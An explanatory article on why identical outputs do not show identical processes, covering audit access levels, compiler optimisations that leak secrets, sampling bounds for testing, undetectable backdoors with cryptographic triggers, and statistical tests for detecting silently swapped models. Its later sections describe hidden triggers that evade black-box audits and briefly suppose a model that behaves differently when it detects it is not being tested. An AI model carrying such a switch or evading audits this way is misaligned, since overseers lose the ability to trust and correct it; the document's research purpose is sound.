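# Same Answers, Different Processes: What AI Audits Must Observe Beyond Outputs

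## What does it mean for two models to give the same answers?

Two systems are output-equivalent if they give the same answers on a stated set of inputs, as seen by a stated observer. Computer scientists have studied output equivalence in ordinary programs since the 1960s. It now matters to people who check AI models for safety, because the most common kind of check compares answers. Two models that give the same answers can still differ in how they compute them, how much computation they use, what they store along the way, what they change in the outside world and whether they stop. These are all procedural differences. Some of them are harmless and some are not, and comparing answers cannot show which are which.

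### Models, agents and audits

A language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and then produces text. It works in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The rule may always pick the most likely token, or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities.

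Nearly all current language models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). These strengths, called weights, stay fixed once training ends, so everyone who uses the model runs the same ones. Activations are the numbers the units compute while processing a particular input, and they change with every prompt.

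Many recent models write a reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought, before the final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints one for a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground. In the trace, the model tries a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean. A user who receives only the answer does not see the earlier guesses.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that plans towards goals, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents.

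An audit is an assessment of an AI system against stated claims, by its developer or by outsiders. What an auditor can learn depends on access, and Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out the main kinds:

- **Black-box access:** the auditor can send inputs and read outputs, and nothing else.
- **White-box access:** the auditor can also read the weights and activations and alter the model, for instance by training it further.
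- **Outside-the-box access:** the auditor can see training data, code, documentation, internal test results and details of deployment.

Partial access to a model's internals is called grey-box access. The kinds of access can't be ranked on a single scale, because an auditor may have all of the weights and know nothing about the training data, or the reverse. Black-box access also hides where an answer came from. If a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter the company has placed around it, and the user sees the same words either way.

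### The same function and the same procedure

Logicians call two things extensionally the same if their external properties match, and intensionally the same if their definitions match. For example, suppose one procedure adds 5 to a number and then doubles the result, while another doubles the number and then adds 10. Both turn 7 into 24, and they give the same answer for every other number too, since 2(n + 5) = 2n + 10. The two procedures compute the same function, so they are extensionally the same but intensionally different.

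The procedures can differ much more than that. Sohail and Ali (2025), in *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, describe a program that searches a hundred million pairs of whole numbers for solutions to an equation and returns the largest, which is 181. A second program just returns 181, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish the two. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) makes the same point about minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points of a network. An efficient method and a search of every possibility give identical results, but the search becomes impractically slow as the network grows.

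Sohail and Ali describe extensional sameness, where two programs give the same output for every input, as the weakest form of equivalence between programs. On a finite set of inputs, we can check it by running both programs on each input, but no general method can check it for every pair of programs on an infinite set. They also list stricter standards, such as having the same compiled instructions or the same text, but these are too strict. For example, renaming a variable changes a program's text without changing anything that matters.

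### Three strengths of "same answers"

People who say that two models give the same answers may mean that the models got the same score on a test, gave the same answer to each question on it, or have the same output distribution on every possible input. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

Suppose models A and B each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If A misses questions 1 to 10 and B misses questions 11 to 20, they disagree on 20 questions. They cannot disagree on more, because at least one model is wrong wherever they disagree, and they make only 20 mistakes in total. If they instead give the same wrong answers to the same ten questions, they never disagree, but each still scores 90%.

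Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a general version for models that sort cases into two classes. If the best model has error rate R and another model's error rate is at most ε higher, the two disagree on at most 2R + ε of the cases. With R = 0.10 and ε = 0, the limit is 0.20, which matches the 20 questions above. They also show that models can reach this limit. In their example of 100 data points, four simple classifiers each get 75 right, any two disagree on 50, and all four agree on none.

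Real models usually disagree less often than the ceiling allows. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a rule of thumb that models differing only in the random choices made during training have an expected disagreement rate roughly equal to their error rate. Two such models with 90% accuracy would disagree on about 10 questions in 100. If the questions are yes-or-no, each model makes ten mistakes, and about five of them are shared. Models with independent errors would share only about one mistake and disagree on about 18 questions.

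Language models from different developers can disagree more. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared published answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Among the models that scored above 60%, pairs disagreed on between 16% and 38% of the questions. The prompts were identical and the models answered without random sampling, so chance does not explain the disagreement. Higher scores leave less room for disagreement, and two models that each score 98% can differ on at most 4 questions in 100. But a few differences can still bias a study's estimate if the errors are concentrated in one group of patients, as Yang and Wang showed in a simulation. Two simulated annotators read patients' notes for side effects of a drug, with 93.6% and 93.8% accuracy. One missed side effects mostly in patients who had taken the drug, and the other mostly in patients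 who had not. The true effect was 1.0, but the first annotator's labels gave an estimate of 0.37 and the second's gave 1.43.

Agreement on each question rules all this out, at least on the questions tested. How much it rules out depends on what counts as an answer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a college admissions experiment in which two scoring models looked alike in aggregate and neither was more lenient, yet they put 73.2% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. The average gap was about one and a half tenths. If an office had recorded only whether each applicant was in the upper or lower half, it would have counted no more conflicts than that, and very likely far fewer.

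Two models can give the same answer to every test question and still assign different probabilities to those answers. For example, A might give "yes" a probability of 51% on some question while B gives it 99%. If the sampling rule always picks the most likely token, both models answer "yes" every time. If it samples at random according to these probabilities, A will answer something else in about 49 runs out of 100 and B in about one.

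A stronger claim is that the two models have identical output distributions, meaning that P_A(y | x) = P_B(y | x) for every input x and every output y. If both models also use the same rule for picking tokens and the same random draws, they will give the same answer to each question and therefore get the same score. Neither implication holds in reverse. The claim can't be established by testing every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different prompts of just ten tokens. It is also still extensional, meaning that it covers everything the two models might return but not how they arrive at it.

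### Four programs that return 500,500

A small example shows what is left over. Here are four programs that return the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

*Loop* starts with a total of zero and adds 1, then 2, and so on up to n. *Formula* computes n(n + 1)/2. *Logger* uses the same formula and also copies n to a file. *Countdown* adds n to its total, lowers n by one, and repeats until n is exactly zero. For n = 1000 all four return 500,500.

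| | Steps for n = 1000 | Values stored on the way | Side effects | Given n = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1,000 additions to the total | 1, 3, 6, 10, … | None | Stops, returns 0 |
| Formula | One addition, one multiplication, one division | 1,001 and 1,001,000 | None | Stops, returns 10 |
| Logger | As Formula, plus a write to disk | As Formula | A file containing n | Stops, returns 10, writes −5 |
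| Countdown | 1,000 additions to the total, 1,000 subtractions from n | 1,000, 1,999, 2,997, … | None | Never stops |

Countdown fails on −5 because it moves to −6, then −7, and never reaches zero, where it would stop (assuming, as in Python, that whole numbers can grow without limit). The last column also shows that Loop finds nothing to add and returns 0, while Formula gives (−5)(−4)/2 = 10. Neither result is a mistake, because "the sum from 1 to n" has no agreed meaning for negative n. The programs are extensionally the same on the whole numbers from zero up, but not on the negative numbers.

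Whether the four programs are equivalent therefore depends on which inputs the person comparing them can enter and what that person can observe. Someone who can enter only numbers from zero up, and who sees only the returned value, cannot tell the four programs apart. If that person can also enter −5, Loop, Formula and Countdown no longer match, but Formula and Logger still return the same value, as they do for every number. Telling those two apart requires looking at the disk. A stopwatch can distinguish Loop from Formula when n is large, because at a billion Loop needs a billion additions and Formula still needs three operations. Inspecting memory can distinguish Loop from Countdown even at n = 1000, because halfway through the additions Loop holds a total of 125,250 and Countdown holds 375,250.

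An observer consists of a set of inputs X and a rule r for what to record from each run. Programs P and Q are equivalent for that observer if r(P, x) = r(Q, x) for every x in X. Adding inputs to X or recording more from each run can split a group of equivalent programs but can never merge two groups. In the theory of programming languages, the observer is often the rest of the software, and two pieces of code count as equivalent only if they are interchangeable inside every larger program.

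### Is there one right observer?

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that there is no correct observer, one that would catch every real difference in method but ignore renamed variables. In their view, the everyday notion of "the same algorithm" is too unsettled for any precise relation to capture.

One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. A modern version uses division with remainders, while a version closer to Euclid's text uses repeated subtraction. For the pair 1000 and 1, the modern version needs one division and the older one needs 999 subtractions, so they appear to be different procedures. But a very simple machine that stores numbers as rows of strokes would most naturally divide by repeated subtraction, and on that machine the two versions are the same. Whether they count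 as the same procedure therefore depends on the level of description.

Blass and colleagues' reply to a second example is more useful to an auditor. They describe two programs that reach the same result in a single step. On a natural reading, one looks up 7 stored values and the other looks up all 63 and one more. The programs are equivalent in a description that gives only the state before and after the step. Blass and colleagues accept this, and add that anyone who cares about the number of lookups should include the lookups in the description.

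Other theorists are less pessimistic, though none restores a single standard. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, calls the judgement subjective and offers different relations for different purposes. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) proposes a family of relations, each of which captures the intuitive notion to some degree. An auditor needs only a comparison fine enough to reveal the differences that could do harm, and does not have to settle the true meaning of "same algorithm".

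An auditor's access largely determines which comparisons are possible. Like the person reading returned values, a black-box auditor would pass Logger as a copy of Formula. An auditor with white-box access can also see memory. Neither kind of access is sure to reveal the file, because in a deployed AI system the software around the model often writes the files, and an auditor would need that software's code or records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluation reports state the system's version, the environment, the task, how testers drew out the behaviour and the criteria for success. A report that two models match should also list what the auditor recorded besides the answers.

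## How can programs with the same outputs differ in security?

Compilers translate code into instructions for a processor and rewrite it to run faster. Computer scientists have proved that many of these rewrites never change a program's results. Some of the same rewrites leave passwords in memory, or let an outsider work out a key from how long the program takes. The proofs are correct, but they apply only to observers who see just the results, and attackers can often observe memory or timing too.

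### Interchangeable code

Programming-language theorists call the larger program around a piece of code its context. Two pieces of code are contextually equivalent if swapping one for the other never changes how the larger program behaves. The usual definition, which Patrignani and Garg (2018) give in *Robustly-Safe Compilation, or Efficient Secure Compilation*, considers only whether the whole program runs forever. Under this definition, P and Q are equivalent if, for every context C, C[P] runs forever exactly when C[Q] does.

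This test can also detect other differences, because a context can turn them into a difference in whether the program stops. If P returns 5 and Q returns 6, a context can loop forever on 5 and stop on 6.

Whether programs with the same outputs differ in security depends on what an observer can do, as with the four summing programs above. Formula and Logger are equivalent only if no observer can read files, and Loop and Formula are equivalent for inputs of zero or more only if no observer can measure running time.

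### What no general procedure can decide

Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, concerns properties of what programs compute rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the property holds. "Gives the same results as program Q" is such a property, so no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they give the same results.

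The proof uses any program A and any input i to construct a new program T, which first runs A on i, ignores the result, and then returns the square of its own input n. T computes squares if A stops on i, and never returns anything if A runs forever. A checker that could always determine whether T agrees with a squaring program could therefore determine whether A stops on i, which no procedure can do for every program and input.

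The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular pairs of programs. It also concerns programs with no limit on time or memory, whereas a fixed neural network that runs for a bounded number of steps has finitely many weights and stores each number in a limited number of bits. It also has finitely many possible inputs up to any given length, so a computer could in principle try every one.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, show that the difficulty of predicting a network's behavior can depend heavily on the step limit. They study networks only four units wide that take each output as their next input, and ask whether any starting point in one region ever leads to another region. If the step limit is written in tally marks, the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every case. If the limit is written in binary, where 31 digits can stand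 for more than a billion steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, meaning that provably no method is fast on every case. With no limit, the problem is undecidable. Their networks compute with exact fractions, which can hold unlimited information, whereas an endless run on hardware with a fixed number of bits would eventually repeat itself.

A finite network can get unlimited memory by writing to external storage. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) attach small networks to a grid of cells that grows as needed, and prove that such networks can then carry out any computation. An AI agent that can create files without limit is closer to this arrangement than to a network on its own.

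Finite problems can still be very hard. In a ReLU network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of linear pieces. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) study how hard it is to decide whether a given network's function has more than one piece. For networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output), they give a polynomial-time method, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For networks with two or more hidden layers, the problem is NP-hard.

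Both results also apply to comparing two networks. Subtracting one network's output from the other's gives a third network, and the two agree everywhere exactly when the third has a single piece that equals zero. This makes the comparison fast for networks with one hidden layer. Conversely, a fast comparison for deeper networks would give a fast way to check whether a network has a single piece, because one could compare it with the only linear formula that fits it at a few well-chosen points.

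Most large language models are transformers, which weigh every part of a text against the others. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) analyse a simplified transformer that accepts or rejects texts of any length. Deciding whether two such transformers agree on every text is EXPSPACE-complete and, under standard assumptions, takes doubly exponential time. The shortest text that one of them accepts can be doubly exponentially long, and on all shorter texts it gives the same answers as a transformer that rejects everything. Real models have a maximum input length, which rules out this extreme case but still leaves far too many inputs to test.

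### The key that stays in memory

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) begins with a function that handles a secret key. The function reads the key into a variable, uses it, and then sets the variable to zero so that an attacker can't find the key in memory later. The compiler undoes this precaution when it optimizes the code.

1. It searches for any instruction that reads the variable after the variable becomes zero, and finds none.
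2. An assignment that nothing reads is called a dead store. Deleting it saves time and cannot affect the result, so the compiler deletes it. GCC, a widely used compiler, does this by default whenever optimisation is on.
3. When the function returns, the program marks the function's memory as free for reuse but does not erase it.
4. The key stays there until other data overwrites it. A flaw elsewhere in the application, or a saved copy of the memory, can now expose it.

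The function returns the same value for every input, with or without the wipe, and researchers have proved the optimisation correct by several methods. Writing the wipe differently may not prevent its removal. In a second example, a function returns a scrambled form of a password, and the compiler may delete the wipe whether the programmer calls a standard memory-clearing routine or zeroes the characters one at a time. Programmers can mark a variable so that the compiler leaves it alone, but D'Silva and colleagues report that programmers often misuse the marking and compilers sometimes mishandle it. Turning off all optimisation can make a program about five times slower.

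### Three classes of failure

D'Silva and colleagues sort such failures into three classes. The example of the key belongs to the class they call persistent state, in which data remains after the programmer meant it to disappear. Other optimisations can have the same effect. Inlining copies a function's body into the code that calls it, so the function's secrets stay in memory until the caller finishes. Code motion changes the order of instructions. In one example, the source code loads a secret only after checking that the program has the right privileges, while the optimised code loads the secret first and erases it if the check fails.

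The second class involves undefined behaviour. The C standard leaves the results of some operations undefined, such as a signed number growing too large for its storage, and the compiler may optimise as if these cases never occur. D'Silva and colleagues describe a function that reserves memory for a list. It multiplies the number of items by the size of each, and stops if the product is smaller than the number of items, since that means the multiplication has overflowed. The compiler may delete this check. With 32-bit numbers, a request for 1,073,741,824 four-byte items then wraps round to a size of zero, and the program can go on to use memory that it never reserved. Unlike deleting the wipe, deleting the check can change the output, but it still counts as correct because the standard requires no particular output when the multiplication overflows. Optimisations based on undefined behaviour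 have opened exploitable holes in the Linux kernel.

The third class is side channels, which are indirect signs of a computation, such as its running time or power use. In one example, a programmer balances the two branches of a key check so that each does three multiplications and three additions. In one branch all three results are the same, so the compiler calculates the value once and multiplies it by three. That branch now finishes sooner, and anyone with a precise enough clock can tell which branch ran.

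According to D'Silva and colleagues, the correctness proofs miss these failures because they model the program's state but not the machine's. The proofs assume that a function's variables cease to exist when it returns, that no program can use an undefined value, and that timing doesn't matter, none of which is true of real computers.

To fix this, they propose keeping the method of proof but changing the model of the machine. They describe equivalence as a game in which a security analyst picks a run of the compiled program, and the compiler's author must answer with a run of the original that looks the same to a specified observer. If the observer sees only the function's inputs and outputs, the author can always answer, so deleting dead stores is correct. If the observer also sees data left in memory, the analyst can pick a run that no run of the original matches. Adding a clock reading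 to each state would extend the game to timing.

### Checking for leaks

Another option is to check after compilation whether the compiler has introduced a leak. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) show in *Securing A Compiler Transformation* that this is much harder than checking that the program's outputs are unchanged.

They count a program as leaky if two different secrets, with the same public input, lead to different outputs or leave different values in publicly visible variables when the program ends. A rewrite is secure if it adds no leaks of this kind. Their checker takes the original program, the rewritten one and a list of the dead stores the compiler deleted.

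Given that list, a checker can verify correctness in polynomial time by confirming that nothing reads the deleted values and that the two programs are otherwise identical. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the checker handles only one known kind of edit, not arbitrary pairs of programs.

Whether a change to a program adds a leak is undecidable in general. Given any program Y with no inputs or outputs, we can build a program P that runs Y, copies a secret into a visible variable and then sets that variable to zero. Program Q is P without the last step. If Y stops, Q leaves the secret exposed and P does not. If Y never stops, neither program reaches the secret. Removing the last step therefore adds a leak exactly when Y stops, and no algorithm can decide that for every Y.

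The problem can always be solved for programs with finitely many states, but it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Even for finite-state programs without loops, it is co-NP-complete, and no known method is fast on all of them. In a longer version of the paper, Deng and Namjoshi (2018) explain the difference by noting that a wrong result shows up in a single run, whereas a leak shows up only when one compares runs with different secrets.

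Deng and Namjoshi therefore build security into the optimisation. Their version tracks which variables depend on secrets and deletes a dead store only when it can establish that the deletion is safe, so it keeps some that it could have removed. The guarantee covers only new leaks, so any leak in the original program remains. It does not cover side channels or measure how much a program leaks. If the original reveals the last four digits of a credit card number and the rewritten program reveals all of them, the rewrite still counts as secure.

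### Carrying security through translation

Other researchers have looked for a standard that a whole compiler could meet, and the best-known candidate is full abstraction. A compiler is fully abstract if two pieces of source code are contextually equivalent exactly when their compiled versions are. In *Formalization of Security*, Barthe (2026) credits Gordon Plotkin with introducing the idea and Martín Abadi with popularising its use in security.

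Suppose two versions of a library differ only in a password stored in a private variable. If the source language blocks all access to private variables, no outside code written in that language can tell the versions apart. If the compiler is fully abstract, no outside machine code can tell them apart either, so an attacker who links malicious code to the compiled library still cannot read the password.

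Full abstraction preserves some things that have nothing to do with security. Patrignani and Garg note that when the target is assembly language, two equivalent pieces of code must compile to the same size, because surrounding code could otherwise measure their sizes and tell them apart.

Full abstraction can also miss simple failures. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the source language has true and false but the target language has only numbers. The compiler represents the two truth values as 0 and 1. It adds code to every function that takes a truth value, so that the function hangs if it receives 2 and outputs 42 if it receives anything larger. As a result, a function that always returns 0 in the source language can output 42 once compiled. The compiler still passes the test of full abstraction because it adds the same fault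 to all such functions, so the fault can't be used to tell two of them apart.

Abate and colleagues propose standards based on robust property preservation. A program has a property robustly if the property holds whatever code surrounds the program. The compiler must ensure that the property still holds after compilation, whatever machine code surrounds the compiled program. For example, Patrignani and Garg describe a payment function that should ask for a PIN before deducting more than 10 euros. In machine code, an attacker might jump past the check, and a compiler that preserves the property must prevent this. The standards cover different properties. Some only require the compiler to protect the program from interference, while stronger ones require it to hide the program's data or even its code.

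All of these standards depend on what an observer can see. Abate and colleagues define properties over traces, records of events such as inputs and outputs. If the traces don't include times, a compiler can preserve every property of them and still produce code whose timing reveals a key. If time is visible in both languages, Loop and Formula are no longer equivalent, so a fully abstract compiler would not have to hide the difference between them. If the clock exists only in the target language, the compiler would have to make them take equally long. Abate and colleagues call hiding the differences between equivalent programs "hopeless" when there are side channels.

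Cryptographers usually settle for a narrower goal called constant-time programming, which requires that secrets never affect which branch a program takes or which memory addresses it uses. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) tested whether programs still meet this requirement after compilation. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of two common compilers, for six types of processor, and ran the results with different secret keys to see whether the sequence of instructions or memory accesses changed. After they filtered out problems already present in the source code, 7.5% of the 5,716 compiled programs had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 6.4% had at least one memory access that did. One of the affected libraries was HACL\*, whose source code had been formally proven free of such side channels.

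The HACL\* source code chooses between two values using only arithmetic, so that the same instructions run either way. Some versions of the LLVM compiler replaced the arithmetic with a branch, which gives the same value but can run different instructions depending on the choice. Not every such branch allows an attack, and Schneider and colleagues did not measure how serious each one was. Their method can find problems but cannot show that a program has none.

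Compilers can do better when their designers account for timing. Barthe reports machine-checked proofs that Jasmin, a compiler for cryptographic code, and a slightly modified version of CompCert, a verified C compiler, preserve constant-time behaviour. Jasmin can now also wipe a function's working memory before the function returns. *FreeSBee* (2026) describes an addition to CompCert that finds the code paths where secrets matter and removes variations in their running time. It deals mainly with branches and only partly with caching, so it too protects against a particular observer.

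### Where the analogy with trained networks holds

Some of this applies directly to AI systems, because the software that runs a model is ordinary compiled code. The comparison fits the model itself more loosely. Developers often make a version of a model that is cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights in fewer bits, and then check that its answers still match the original's. As with a compiler, a faster version replaces the original, and the check covers only what someone chose to record. Matching answers don't show whether anything else stayed the same, just as a correctness proof doesn't show whether a compiled program leaves keys in memory.

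The analogy fails when it comes to source code. In the example of the key, the precaution is an instruction that a programmer wrote, and an auditor can look for it in the compiled program. Nobody wrote a network's weights line by line, so they contain no such instruction. C also has a standard that defines what most programs should do, but no document fixes a language model's right output for every prompt. Deng and Namjoshi's fast check depends on a list of deleted instructions, and training produces no comparable list because it can change every weight a little at a time. An auditor can compare one network with another, but this can show only that the copy is no less secure than the original, and the copy may share all of the original's faults.

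Papazov and colleagues' experiments are a rare case in which a specification exists. They wrote programs to add, multiply and simulate other computing machines, then trained small networks on records of what those programs read, wrote and did next. One network had 4,335 parameters and learned from 75 such records. The researchers then extracted simple rule tables from the trained networks and proved that the tables follow the original programs exactly. Extending the proofs to the networks themselves required further assumptions, which they supported with tests. They could do this because they had written the target programs, and nobody has written such a program for answering questions in general.

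## How much testing shows that two models agree?

Without a specification or a proof, an auditor can run two models on the same inputs and count the disagreements. If there are none, the models may agree on every input, or they may differ on inputs the auditor didn't try. The more tests the auditor runs without finding a disagreement, the rarer those inputs are likely to be.

Suppose the models disagree on a fraction ε of inputs, and the auditor draws test inputs at random from the same source as real use. One test misses the difference with probability 1 − ε. All of m independent tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To keep the chance of a miss below η, it is enough that

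m ≥ ln(1/η) / ε,

and when ε is small, hardly any fewer tests will do.

For example, suppose two models give different answers to 1 in 100,000 requests, so ε is 0.00001. For a 95% chance of seeing a difference, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the auditor needs about 300,000 tests. With 10,000 tests, the auditor would miss the difference about 90% of the time, since e^(−0.1) is about 0.905. In a service that handles a million requests a day, the two models would give different answers to about ten of them.

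The formula also works in reverse. If m tests show no disagreement, the auditor can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 3/m. Identical answers to all 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro would therefore suggest a rate below about 1 in 4,000, but only for questions like those in the test.

### Triggers that are rare in testing

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies what happens when test inputs do not resemble real use. For example, a self-driving car might be tested with very little snow, then sold to someone who drives through snow on nearly every trip. In Srivastava's model, certain inputs, called triggers, turn on a hidden switch in an unsafe system. Triggers make up at most a fraction ε of test inputs but at least a fraction δ of inputs in use. On every other input, the system behaves exactly like a safe one.

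Let L be the extra harm the unsafe system does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. In use, its average harm exceeds the safe system's by at least δL. An auditor who draws m random test inputs may see no triggers, and then cannot tell which system produced the answers. Srivastava proves that, however the auditor estimates the harm, the average error for at least one of the two systems is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. Suppose triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test inputs (ε) and 1 in 10 inputs in use (δ), and L is 1. The unsafe system's extra harm is then 0.1, and after 10,000 tests the auditor's average error for at least one of the systems is still at least about 0.023.

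An auditor might do better by choosing each input based on earlier answers. To rule this out, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random, so that any new input has the same probability ε of being one. After m queries, the chance of having hit a trigger is at most mε, and the error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε). This formula has ε where the previous one had δ, and in the same example the minimum error falls to about 0.000002. Srivastava notes that randomly scattered triggers are on average no more common in use than in testing, so the construction can't describe a system that passes its tests and then fails often.

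Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but practically impossible to find. A trapdoor one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and it is a trigger if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Random pairs almost never match, but someone with the key can compute a matching second part for any first part, so every input in use can be a trigger. An auditor without the key has almost no chance of finding one in a realistic amount of time.

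This result assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. It also assumes that the auditor can't compute the function. Otherwise the auditor could pick any second part, compute the matching first part and find a trigger on the first try. Someone also has to use the key to feed triggers to the deployed system, so the result applies to sabotage rather than to an oversight like the missing snow.

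Srivastava also analyses an auditor who probes the model's internal state, and finds that the number of samples needed no longer depends on how rare triggers are in testing. But this auditor can sample inputs from real use, which the black-box auditor could not. An auditor who has such samples and can score the harm of the answers doesn't need the probe. By the standard inequality that Srivastava uses, averaging the harm over 738 samples is enough to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Srivastava's formula for the probe requires about 39,500 samples, even if the probe is perfect.

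All of these bounds concern worst cases, and Srivastava notes that they do not imply that typical trained models have hidden switches. A model that could recognise tests could have such a switch, triggered by the absence of signs of a test, which are common in testing and rare in use.

### Alterations that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor in it, so that anyone with a secret key can change its answer to any input by altering the input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. For some restricted models, including certain networks with one hidden layer, even an auditor with the weights and the training data cannot feasibly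 tell a backdoored model from a clean one.

These theorems show what a malicious developer could do, but not that ordinary training produces such backdoors. The result about reading weights does not extend to large language models. An auditor who suspects sabotage may have to look beyond the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that do not require finding the backdoor, such as making the developer prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, including its random choices.

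### Is a company serving the model it advertises?

A more everyday problem is that a company running a model for customers on its servers might save money by storing the weights in fewer bits (quantisation) or by switching to a cheaper model without telling them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of replacing a model with 70 billion parameters with one that has 8 billion. Random sampling makes replies vary from run to run, so customers have to compare distributions of replies rather than individual ones to detect such changes.

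*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether two models' replies come from the same distribution. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from the company and from a trusted copy of the model. The test measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. If both sets come from the same distribution, replies from different sets should be about as similar as replies from the same set. To estimate how large a gap chance could produce, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation each time.

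Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, its median detection rate for quantisation and watermarking (a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written) was 77.4%, but it was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. When a model had been fine-tuned, or trained further, once on each of 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

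They then tested 31 services in the summer of 2024, through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 of the services as different from Meta's originals, and each audit cost less than a dollar. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such differences because they usually have the model pick its most likely token every time.

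The test can also fail to distinguish two models that never give the same reply, no matter how many samples it uses. Suppose one model replies AA or BB and another replies AB or BA, each with equal probability. The test compares replies position by position, and in both models each position is equally likely to hold A or B.

A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. At a detection rate of 77%, an altered model passes nearly one time in four. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models. It cautions that a pass does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

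### When a model disagrees with itself

A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its top-scoring token, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

The cause is rounding. A machine that keeps three digits calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it works from left to right, but as 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. *MarginGate* (2026) explains that this can change the last digits of the tokens' scores, so if two tokens are nearly tied, the model may pick a different one. Every later token then depends on the changed text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a Qwen model gave 80 different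 outputs, even though the model always picked the highest-scoring token.

Engineers can fix the order of addition, but the chip then loses much of its ability to work in parallel. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a compromise in which the system generates text at normal speed, replays it in fixed-size blocks, and discards any tokens that don't match. This method doesn't help an auditor whose hardware or software differs from the company's.

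Karvonen and colleagues instead remove most of the deliberate randomness. If the company and the auditor use the same random seed, an auditor who has the weights can predict nearly every token. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched, and 300 tokens were enough to identify a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly. The method requires a shared seed or replies generated at a temperature of zero.

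In principle, a company could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the right model. One system takes about half an hour per token to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, so proving a 2,000-token reply would take around 41 days.

### Inputs that are sensitive to change

Some companies return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with a model's reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and averaged the logarithms of these probabilities over several requests to reduce noise. They could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 services and found 37 likely changes.

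One letter can be enough, even though the earlier example needed 300,000 tests, because fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights a little. This shifts the probabilities on almost every input. The sampling bound matters when a difference appears on only a few inputs, or when the auditor can't see small shifts in probability.

Most services do not return probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. At a temperature of zero, a model usually keeps producing the same token after a small change to the model if that token was clearly the most likely. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding noise makes the output vary between them, and even a tiny change to the model can make it produce the same one every time. To find such prompts, the auditor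 sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different answers.

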